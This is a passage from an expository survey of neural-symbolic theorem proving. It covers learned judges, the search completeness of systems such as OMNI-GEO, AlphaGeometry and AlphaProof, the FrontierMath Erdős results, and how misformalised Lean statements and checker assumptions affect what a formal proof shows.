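Kong and colleagues argue that using a second neural network as the checker makes correctness only probable, and that even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1 per cent. They give no figures for the second claim, and whether it holds depends on how often the proposer is correct. If 89.5 per cent of proposed grids are correct, as with AKOrN, a judge that accepts every correct grid can also accept about 8.6 per cent of the wrong ones and still meet the 1 per cent limit. If only 2 per cent are correct, it can accept about 0.02 per cent of the wrong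 ones. A learned judge may therefore be good enough for easy problems but not for hard ones.

### Guarantees that depend on each rule

A checker for a whole field of mathematics may contain hundreds of rules, and one bad rule makes it unsound. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence on the rules explicit in OMNI-GEO, a system that solves geometry problems. A language model translates the problem and its diagram into formal facts, then suggests theorems to apply, extra points to construct and equations that might help. A conventional program carries out the deductions and records where each fact came from.

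The model's suggestions may include facts that nobody has proved. The system marks these as open until it can derive them from the original facts. The soundness theorem therefore has the form

$$\text{input facts} \;\land\; \text{open facts used in the derivation} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{answer}.$$

If the derivation uses no open facts, the answer follows from the input alone, no matter how the suggestions were produced. However, the model may still have mistranslated the original problem.

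The theorem also assumes that every rule is sound, that rewriting a fact never changes its meaning, and that the equation solver returns a value only if it follows from the equations. For example, if a coordinate satisfies $x^2 = 9$, the solver must not return $x = 3$, because $x$ could also be $-3$. It may return $x = 3$ if $x$ is a length, since lengths are positive.

One of the published rules shows why each rule needs checking. Suppose that a plane $U$ contains the points $B$, $C$ and $D$, that the line $AD$ is perpendicular to both $BD$ and $CD$, and that $AD$ does not lie in $U$. The rule concludes that $AD$ is perpendicular to $U$. This is correct if $B$, $C$ and $D$ form a triangle. But if they lie on one line, $AD$ only has to be perpendicular to that line, and it can meet the plane at 45 degrees. So the rule is sound only if the program excludes this case elsewhere, for example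 in its definition of a plane through three points.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the proposer, OMNI-GEO solved 94.2 per cent of a set of plane geometry problems and 89.8 per cent of a set of solid geometry problems, compared with 71.6 and 61.7 per cent for the model alone. When Xu and colleagues stopped the model from suggesting constructions and equations, the system's average over three test sets fell from 90.8 to 71.5 per cent. Much of the system's success therefore depends on suggestions that start out unproved, so it has to track which ones it has since derived. It labels each result as grounded, as dependent on open facts, or as "procedural", and Xu and colleagues do not count procedural results as proofs.

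## Does a system with a checker find every answer?

A sound checker keeps wrong answers out, but it doesn't find right ones. In theory the exhaustive search described earlier fixes this, because a program that checks every possible text in order of length eventually reaches any proof that exists. (Lean's kernel can run forever on some inputs, so the program has to give each text a short time limit and return to it later with a longer one.)

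With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are $100^n$ texts of length $n$. At a billion checks per second, checking every text of six characters takes about 17 minutes. This search would prove the theorem `flip_and` from the previous section, because Lean accepts the six-character text `h.symm` as a proof. Checking every text of ten characters takes about 3,000 years, and every text of twenty takes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ years. Almost any checker therefore gives a system that is complete in the limit, but this does not determine what the system can find in a useful amount of time.

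### Sampling from a language model

A language model reaches plausible proofs much sooner than an alphabetical list does. Suppose that each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after a thousand attempts and 99 per cent after about 4,600. For any $p$ greater than zero, this chance approaches 100 per cent as the number of attempts grows, so sampling is also complete in the limit.

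However, $p$ can be extremely small. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the model gives each word of a 200-word proof a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of $0.9^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. The model would need more than a billion attempts on average to write that particular proof, although other proofs of the same theorem may be more likely.

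The guarantee also depends on how the program chooses words. A language model normally gives every word in its vocabulary some probability, but many programs discard the unlikely ones. Suppose the model gives these probabilities to the first word of a Lean proof:

| Tactic | Probability |
|---|---|
| `simp` | 0.90 |
| `ring` | 0.06 |
| `linarith` | 0.03 |
| `induction` | 0.01 |

A common rule keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95. Here it keeps `simp` and `ring` and discards the other two, including `induction`. If every proof of the theorem has to start with `induction`, $p$ is exactly zero and more attempts do not help. A limit on the length of the output also makes $p$ zero for theorems whose proofs all exceed it. Repeated attempts do not help if the system always chooses the most likely word, because every attempt then produces the same text.

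Discarding unlikely words helps to keep useless ones out of long texts. If 1 per cent of the probability at each step belongs to useless words, a text of 200 words avoids all of them only 13 per cent of the time. A program can make $p$ positive again by running, say, one attempt in every hundred without the cut-off, while the other 99 still benefit from it.

### Learned guidance without losing completeness

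The same remedy works for resolution provers, which stay complete as long as their search is fair, meaning that it never postpones an inference indefinitely. Such a prover keeps a growing list of clauses and repeatedly picks one to combine with those it has already processed. A neural network can rank the unprocessed clauses by how useful they look. But if the prover always picks the top-ranked clause, it may never pick a necessary clause with a low rank, because better-ranked ones keep arriving.

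The prover can avoid postponing a clause forever by keeping the same clauses in a second queue, ordered by age. It might take nine clauses from the learned ranking, then the oldest waiting clause, and repeat. A clause with $k$ older ones ahead of it then waits for at most $10(k+1)$ picks, because new clauses join the age queue behind it. This makes the search fair however bad the ranking is, so the network can slow the prover down but can't make it incomplete.

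Programs that search a tree of possible steps can achieve something similar with a formula. The geometry system OMNI-GEO, described in the previous section, chooses the step with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n},$$

where $Q$ is the step's average result so far (between 0 and 1), $P$ is the probability it had at the start, $n$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the current position, and $c$ is a constant. For an untried step, $n = 0$, so the second term grows without limit as $N$ increases. Take $c = 1.5$, as in OMNI-GEO, and suppose that one step has $P = 0.99$ and keeps scoring 0.9, while another has $P = 0.01$ and starts with $Q = 0$. The program first tries the second step after about 3,800 visits. If $P$ were zero, it would never try it.

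Xu and colleagues prove that, if the program keeps returning to a position, it also keeps returning to every available step there with positive $P$. The program uses a related formula to decide whether the network or the rules should suggest the next steps. Replacing a fixed schedule with this formula raised the average score on three test sets from 85.7 to 90.8 per cent. The proof assumes an unlimited search, so its guarantee did not apply to the actual runs, which had a maximum depth of 15 steps and a budget of about 600 seconds per problem.

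### AlphaGeometry

A geometry prover can apply every rule it has and still miss a proof. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that addresses this problem by combining a rule-based engine with a language model.

The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules, such as those for similar triangles, until it finds nothing new. It also does algebra by Gaussian elimination. For example, if

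$$a - b = b - c \quad \text{and} \quad d - c = a - d,$$

then $b$ and $d$ are both half of $a + c$, so the engine adds the fact $b = d$. Angles fit this form directly, and ratios of lengths fit it after taking logarithms.

The engine always halts because a finite set of points allows only finitely many facts of the kinds it handles. But it works only with the points it has, and many proofs need another one. Trinh and colleagues give the example of proving that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal in a triangle $ABC$ with $AB = AC$. The engine can't find a proof with these three points, so the language model adds the midpoint $D$ of $BC$. The triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal.

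The engine can't try every point that could be added, because there are infinitely many. Instead, the language model proposes one and the engine works out its consequences. A useless point only wastes time. The model and the engine alternate until they reach the goal or the 16-round limit.

Very few geometry proofs existed in a form suitable for training, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They ran the engine on nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion. For example, a proof that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point may use the points where two of them reach the opposite sides. Such points appeared in 9 million of the 100 million proofs, and the model learned to suggest them from those examples.

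The test consisted of 30 geometry problems set since 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students.

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Gröbner bases | 4 |
| Wu's method | 10 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules, algebra and points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules, algebra and points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
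| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Gröbner bases and Wu's method turn a problem into polynomial equations. In theory both can decide all 30 problems, but within 48 hours per problem they solved only 4 and 10, respectively. AlphaGeometry solved 25 with no such guarantee. It uses beam search, keeping the 512 most promising sets of new points, so it can discard the only useful set. Trinh and colleagues found that it still solved 21 problems when it kept only 8 sets.

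Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84 per cent of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 per cent for the first version. Much of the gain came from a richer language for stating problems, which covers 88 per cent of them, up from 66. AlphaGeometry2 therefore solved about 95 per cent of the problems it could express. It could not express most of the problems it failed to solve, such as those about inequalities or solid figures, so no amount of search would have solved them.

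Chervonyi and colleagues also made the engine over 300 times faster. On 25 problems that it can't solve alone, it now derives every fact it can in about 3.4 seconds on average instead of nearly 20 minutes, so the system has time to try adding many more points. Another change lets the system add a point that may coincide with an existing one. To prove that the crossing point $X$ of two lines lies on a circle, it can add a point $X'$ where the first line meets the circle, prove that $X'$ is also on the second line, and conclude that $X' = X$.

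These scores are out of date. Xu and colleagues cite a later system, TongGeometry, that solved all 30 problems in the original test. A system can also find new points without a neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, which uses hand-written heuristics to choose points to try, such as midpoints, reflections and intersections of lines and circles. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), this method is also enough for gold-medal-level results.

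### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, searches for proofs in Lean, so it isn't restricted to geometry. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that its network reads the current goal, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Lean carries out the tactics and rejects invalid ones, and a tree search uses a formula like OMNI-GEO's to decide where to continue.

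A tactic is a piece of text, so no list can contain every possible next step. AlphaProof samples a few tactics and adds more when the search keeps returning to the same position. A tactic missing from the first samples can therefore still appear later.

To train AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these and learned from its successes. Mistranslated statements were still useful for practice because they were valid problems too.

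If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further for that problem. It generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and possible lemmas, and learns from those it solves. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for different amounts of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The last two rows include this extra training.

| Average computing time per problem | Past IMO problems, excluding geometry | Putnam problems |
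|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first, and the share of IMO problems solved rises from a third to less than three fifths. The gains also varied by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of the number theory problems but only 20.3 per cent of those in combinatorics.

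At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry and missed the other two, both in combinatorics. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, while students have four and a half hours for three problems.

### Formal provers in 2026

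AlphaProof scored as high as 99.6 per cent on miniF2F, an older set of high-school contest problems, so that test can no longer distinguish the best provers. Newer tests use practical verification work or problems that nobody has solved.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a prover that proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems it was tested on from the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs in Isabelle. An earlier system based on language models had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 per cent. The new prover repairs some of its model's invalid steps and runs programs that look for counterexamples to each new goal. A goal with a genuine counterexample has no proof, so discarding it loses nothing, whereas discarding a goal because a network gives it a low score can lose a proof.

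A much harder test measures coverage on open problems under a fixed budget. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems of very uneven difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation that passed comparator, the strict checking tool described in the previous section.

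OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. The result depends on the budget, which was $300 per conjecture. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405. The run went over budget because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and the software underestimated them, so attempts that reached the limit had really cost about $550.

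That conjecture, problem 1, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as $\{1, 2, 4, 8\}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with different settings and often larger budgets. Across all attempts, including the original run, it settled five conjectures.

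| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A single attempt at problem 548 or 571 would probably have failed to find the proof. If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, ten independent attempts would find a proof 98 per cent of the time. Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, about three for each. Three failures are weak evidence about any one of these conjectures, since at 95 per cent confidence the success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

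### What a failed search shows

A failed search for a proof doesn't show that the statement is false, but it is stronger evidence against the statement when the prover succeeds more often on similar true statements. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false. If the prover finds proofs for 90 per cent of similar true statements, a failure lowers the probability that this one is true from 50 to 9 per cent. If it finds proofs for only 3 per cent, a failure lowers the probability to 49.2 per cent.

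Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's October release. At least 12 of the 17 were problems that every attempt described above had failed to solve.

A prover can search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, for instance by alternating between them. This at most doubles the work, and the search eventually halts if the statement can be proved or disproved from the axioms. AlphaProof used disproofs at the IMO, where some problems ask for an unknown answer, such as all functions with a certain property. A language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest.

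The Erdős test includes a case where a system needs to look for disproofs. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and the test has a separate conjecture for each. At most one can be true, so a system that searched only for proofs would fail on at least two of them.

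Even a search for both a proof and a refutation can run forever, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some statements are independent of the axioms, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. One example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that it is independent of the standard axioms of set theory. Proving independence takes a separate argument. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that some of their 68 conjectures could be independent of Lean's axioms.

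A result can be valuable without proving or disproving a conjecture. If someone showed that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, for example, mathematicians would often accept that as a resolution for now. The test gives no credit for such results, so a model could make real progress and still score zero.

A search can also fail because Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, lacks a necessary result. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof in prose. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. The prose proof could cite that theorem, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. A long enough search would also prove the missing theorem, but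 with a budget of $300, the gap can prevent a model that has found a correct argument from completing the formal proof.

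## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A model passed the FrontierMath Erdős test by proving or refuting a Lean statement, so the result depends on whether that statement matches Erdős's problem. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from an existing library. A program translated the other 18 from English, and Bloom then compared each translation with the original. A person had to review the translations because Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the English.

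No program could prove that a formal statement matches the English sentence it is meant to express. Such a proof would need an exact definition of what the English sentence means, and that definition would be another formal statement that someone would have to compare with the English. Lean users call a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one a misformalisation.

### True theorems with the wrong meaning

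Familiar notation can have an unexpected meaning in Lean. The natural numbers include no negative ones, but Lean's subtraction has to return a natural number for every pair of inputs, so Lean defines $a - b$ as $0$ whenever $b$ is larger than $a$. Similarly, it defines $a / 0$ as $0$. Lean therefore accepts all three of these theorems:

```
example : (2 - 3 : ℕ) + 3 = 3 := rfl
example : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 5 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
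example : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

(The word `example` introduces a theorem without a name, and the angle brackets hold a value together with a proof that it works.)

The first line shows that $(a - b) + b = a$ fails for natural numbers when $a$ is less than $b$, since $(2 - 3) + 3$ becomes $0 + 3$. The identity is true for integers, but stating it for natural numbers without the condition $b \leq a$ makes it false, so no prover could prove it. The other two lines show false statements becoming true. The equations $x = x - 5$ and $1/x = 0$ have no solution in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean $0$ solves both.

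None of this makes Lean unsound. In Lean, the law $(a/b) \cdot b = a$ requires $b \neq 0$, so nobody can use it to derive a contradiction from $1/0 = 0$. The theorems are correct for Lean's subtraction and division, and they mislead only readers who assume the usual meanings.

A theorem can also be true because its hypotheses contradict each other:

```
theorem vacuous (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = n + 1 := by
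  omega
```

The `omega` tactic handles simple arithmetic with whole numbers. Here it derives a contradiction from the two hypotheses, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. No number is both below 3 and above 5, so the theorem is true but applies to no number.

This also happens by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem from the CombiBench test set in which $N$ was meant to be the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version required that no number below $N$ be a period. But $0$ is below $N$, and shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no sequence could meet the requirement. A prover could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics.

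### Erdős problems solved on a technicality

Problem 480 on the Erdős list concerns infinite sequences $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ of numbers between 0 and 1. It asks whether there are always infinitely many pairs $m, n$ with

$$|x_{m+n} - x_m| \leq \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}\,n}.$$

The Lean version should have excluded $n = 0$, but it excluded $m = 0$ instead. With $n = 0$, the left side is $|x_m - x_m| = 0$, and the right side is a division by zero, which Lean evaluates as $0$. The inequality then holds for every $m$, which gives infinitely many pairs. John Baez reports that Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, found this trivial proof.

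Aristotle's solution of problem 124 in November 2025 is harder to classify. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, confirmed in Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder one appeared in a joint 1996 paper, and Aristotle solved the one from two obscure 1997 problem collections. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explains that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result.

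Ammanamanchi and colleagues call problem 124 a misformalisation, but the Lean code essentially followed Erdős's own wording, so the main mistake was not in the code. Even a perfect translator would have produced the easy version. Bloom suggests that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in 1997, but stresses that this is speculation.

People also introduce mistakes when they restate a problem. Problem 918 asks for a very large graph in which every subgraph of a certain infinite size needs *at most* a countably infinite number of colours. One of the original papers includes "at most", but a later paper and the website left it out, which changed the requirement to *exactly* that number. A subgraph with no edges needs only one colour, so the altered problem has a trivial answer. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), comments on the website and a run of AlphaProof exposed the error.

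*Formal Conjectures* describes the library from which Adamczewski and Bloom took most of their statements. Google DeepMind maintains the library with outside contributors. It contains 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. The contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations.

| Source of the error | Example | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | a misplaced bracket | 9 |
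| Lean's types and operators | subtraction that stops at zero | 103 |
| Mistranslation | a missing hypothesis or wrong quantifier | 140 |
| Unstated convention in the source | "for all $N$" where the author meant all large $N$ | 23 |
| Error in repeating the problem | "exactly" for "at most" | 15 |
| Mistake in the original | Erdős problem 728 | 1 |

About 87 per cent of these errors arose in the translation into Lean. The rest were in the English, and fixing them requires both someone who knows the subject and someone who knows Lean.

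### How common are misformalised statements?

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures audited a fixed set of 100 statements, mostly theorems with known proofs, and found 14 that did not match the intended problem. Seven of these differed slightly but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The maintainers regard 14 per cent as a lower bound, since an audit can miss errors. The errors have little effect on the results for this set. Claude Opus 5 proved 68 of the 100 statements using Lean tools, and at most three of those proofs could be of a weakened claim.

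The same error rate does much more harm among open problems, because a system is far more likely to solve a statement with a loophole than a genuine research problem. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open problems have a trivially provable Lean version, and that a prover solves all 30 along with 1 per cent of the others. It then returns about 40 proofs, and three quarters of them are about the wrong problem, although Lean has correctly accepted every one. In practice, AlphaProof regularly attempts the whole library, and when the maintainers inspect its results, they mostly find misformalisations.

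Older test sets have higher error rates. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) corrected more than 300 of the 488 statements in miniF2F, the set of contest problems mentioned earlier. Most of the faults were mismatches or simplifications, such as a Lean version that supplies the answer contestants had to find. Sixteen problems were unprovable. The set dates from 2021, and people were still finding errors in it in April 2025, according to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025).

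Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for errors with a program that flags risky patterns, such as division by a term it can't prove is nonzero, and looks for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. It produced 4,833 warnings on 13 versions of five test sets, and 398 of the warnings came with a certificate that the statement was defective. Several versions contain the same problems and many warnings are false alarms, so these counts are not error rates. Half of the certified defects (199) came from one set that declared its problems as axioms, which would let a prover "prove" a problem by citing it.

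Misformalisation can lower or raise a prover's score. Researchers repaired 20 defective statements that no prover could have proved, and afterwards one prover solved three of them and another solved two. On another test set, the provers' scores fell after people repaired statements that were too weak.

### How faithful is automatic formalisation?

People can't translate every problem into Lean by hand, so researchers train language models to do it. Lean checks only that a translation compiles, so it will accept one that means something different from the original problem. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by using language models to translate the Lean statement back into English and judge whether the result matches the original.

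Ospanov and colleagues compared such a judge with human experts. They tested two translation models, Herald and Kimina, on half of miniF2F, allowing either one attempt per problem or up to 128. The table shows the percentage of problems with a translation rated faithful.

| Translator | Attempts | Language-model judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5 | 62.7 |
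| Kimina | 1 | 58.6 | 88.1 |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4 | 90.6 |

With one attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts. With up to 128 attempts, Herald's score rose by 48 points according to the judge but by only 7 according to the experts. As with proofs in prose, repeated attempts gave a fallible grader more chances to accept a mistake. Herald's published score of 97 per cent came from this kind of judge.

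The researchers then connected each translator to a prover. Kimina with the prover Goedel V2 solved 77.5 per cent of the test problems when every proof that Lean accepted counted, but 49.2 per cent when proofs of greatly simplified problems earned no credit. On a corrected version of the test set, the same rule lowered the figure only from 74.2 to 69.7 per cent.

Language models are more useful for screening translations than for approving them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems whose faults were already known. It found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were right. A reviewer who read only the flagged statements would catch most of the errors but spend most of the time on false alarms. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so current models may do better.

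### Everyday language

Contracts, laws and ordinary descriptions are harder to translate than mathematics because their authors didn't write them with exact definitions in mind. Suppose a club's rules state that "all members may not vote by post". Write $M(x)$ for "$x$ is a member" and $V(x)$ for "$x$ may vote by post". The sentence could mean either

$$\forall x\,(M(x) \Rightarrow \neg V(x)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \neg\forall x\,(M(x) \Rightarrow V(x)).$$

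On the first reading, no member may vote by post, and on the second, at least one member may not. Asked whether a particular member may vote by post, a sound solver answers "no" on the first reading and "unknown" on the second. Each answer is correct for the formula the solver received, so neither shows which formula the club intended.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, built a system that translates short explanations into the language of Isabelle. In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman sit on a park bench, and the claim to prove is that people are outside. The explanation "A man and woman are at the park" becomes

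$$\exists x\,y\,z.\ \text{Man}(x) \land \text{Woman}(y) \land \text{Park}(z) \land \text{At}(x,z) \land \text{At}(y,z).$$

This formula means that *some* man and *some* woman are at a park, not necessarily the pair on the bench. Isabelle couldn't complete the proof anyway, because it had no premise that men and women are people or that parks are outside. The system therefore prompts the language model to revise the explanation and tries again.

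Such revisions can add false premises, so the system runs two checks. A language model looks for claims that are too broad, such as "all animals are mammals". The system also replaces the goal with "False" and uses Isabelle to try to prove it. If Isabelle succeeds, the premises contradict each other and would prove anything. If it fails, the premises may still be contradictory, because the search may have missed the proof.

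With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, Isabelle initially verified 41 of 100 explanations from one data set, and 95 after up to ten rounds of revision. Automatic measures of faithfulness also improved by 18 to 40 per cent over an earlier system on three data sets. But each final proof is about the revised explanation, so the 95 doesn't measure how many original explanations were valid.

In *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the language model may propose only basic facts that a text could contain, such as "the agreement covers oral information". A conventional program must derive the conclusion by rules. The system answers only if two separate translations lead to the same answer, and another call to a language model compares the facts with the text.

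On a set of questions about contracts, this last comparison removed a quarter of the wrong answers that DeepSeek's two translations had agreed on, but it also left more questions unanswered. Li and colleagues prove that their system is sound if the comparison with the text is sound, but they haven't established that it is. They point out that the model checking the facts can misread the text in the same way as the model that proposed them.

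### Reference statements and tests

In February 2026, as people waited for the official solutions to the First Proof problems, Tao warned that a "Lean certificate" can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system wrote the proof without supervision from a Lean expert. He said the proof may use axioms beyond the standard three or code that tampers with Lean, or the formal statement may contain a subtle error that lets someone prove it on a technicality. He considers the risk of such an error particularly high when an AI system also wrote the statement.

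One remedy is for experts to write the formal statement before anyone searches for a proof. They then can't adjust it, even unconsciously, to fit the proof they have, and others have time to find mistakes. The Formal Conjectures library has already been used this way. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, two famous questions in geometry, others confirmed both with Lean proofs of statements already in the library. An early statement can still be wrong, as the 291 corrections show.

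When a question asks for a value, a solver can give a formally correct answer that isn't what was meant. It can answer `1 / 2 * 2 = ?` with the fraction $1$ or the natural number $0$, because natural-number division rounds $1/2$ down to $0$. The library avoids this ambiguity by fixing the type of the answer in advance. A person still has to judge whether the answer is informative, since "the smallest $n$ with this property" is a correct but useless answer to a question that asks for the smallest such $n$.

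Test lemmas can catch errors in definitions. Formal Conjectures once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of $x^i$ to be odd for every $i$. No polynomial satisfied this definition, because the coefficients beyond the highest power are all $0$, which is even. An attempt to prove that $x + 1$ has odd coefficients would have revealed the error. A similar test for a theorem is to exhibit one object that satisfies all its hypotheses, which rules out a contradiction like the one in `vacuous`. Formal Conjectures now has 2,144 test statements, though they cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

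Proving two formal definitions equivalent shows that they agree in every case. For example, mathematicians call a set perfect if it is closed and has no isolated points. An early version of the ProofNet test set wrote out its own definition of this, and a later version uses Mathlib's. A Lean proof that the two are equivalent would show that any difference in wording is harmless. Mathlib's definition could still be wrong, but many more people have read and used it.

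The equivalence has to be between definitions rather than proved theorems, because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent. "There are infinitely many primes" is equivalent to $2 + 2 = 4$ because both are true, so proving that a new theorem is equivalent to a known one doesn't show that they mean the same thing.

### Comparing a proof with the reference

Even with a good reference statement, a submitted file may prove something else. Jason Rute raised this problem in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum. A file can easily declare contradictory assumptions far above the theorem, where a reader may overlook them. Lean can add these to the theorem as hypotheses, and the list of axioms would look normal because a hypothesis is not an axiom. A file can also redefine a symbol such as $+$ before using it.

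Comparator (described earlier) and a similar program called SafeVerify detect such changes by comparing the submission with a trusted statement, which Rute calls a challenge file. Neither can detect a misformalisation in the challenge file. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on several Erdős problems, considers misformalisation the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

Rute wants challenge files for many open problems and clear guidance on what counts as a Lean proof of one. Kevin Buzzard doubts that guidance will help with people who believe whatever a language model tells them, since they won't read the guidance. Elliot Glazer is also thinking of serious mathematicians, such as a referee who receives a paper that leaves the proof of a technical lemma to Lean. The best advice for that referee at present is probably to consult a Lean expert.

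Timothy Chow considers a lemma in a new paper harder to deal with than a famous conjecture. Many people can examine one statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a new lemma has no reference statement, so the referee must compare the Lean with the English alone. For some famous problems, though, nobody can yet write a short challenge file. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal, and Buzzard noted in November 2025 that Mathlib did not yet define either of them.

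## Can the checker itself be wrong?

Suppose a formal statement means exactly what its author intended, and Lean accepts a proof of it. The theorem can still be false, for one of three reasons:

- Lean's logic might be inconsistent, so that correct use of its rules proves a falsehood.
- The kernel's code might apply the rules incorrectly.
- Some program around the kernel, such as the one that reads the file or displays the theorem, might alter what the kernel checks.

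Another kernel can catch a mistake in the code of the first, but it is no help if both correctly apply inconsistent rules.

### What a proof of soundness has to assume

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean's logic, if consistent, cannot prove that it never proves a falsehood. Let $T$ be the theory that a checker implements. If the checker is sound, then $T$ has no proof of $0 = 1$, so $T$ is consistent. This inference can be carried out inside $T$, so if $T$ could prove the checker sound, it could also prove its own consistency. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can do that. Any proof that the checker is sound must therefore use an assumption that $T$ cannot prove.

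(A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent.)

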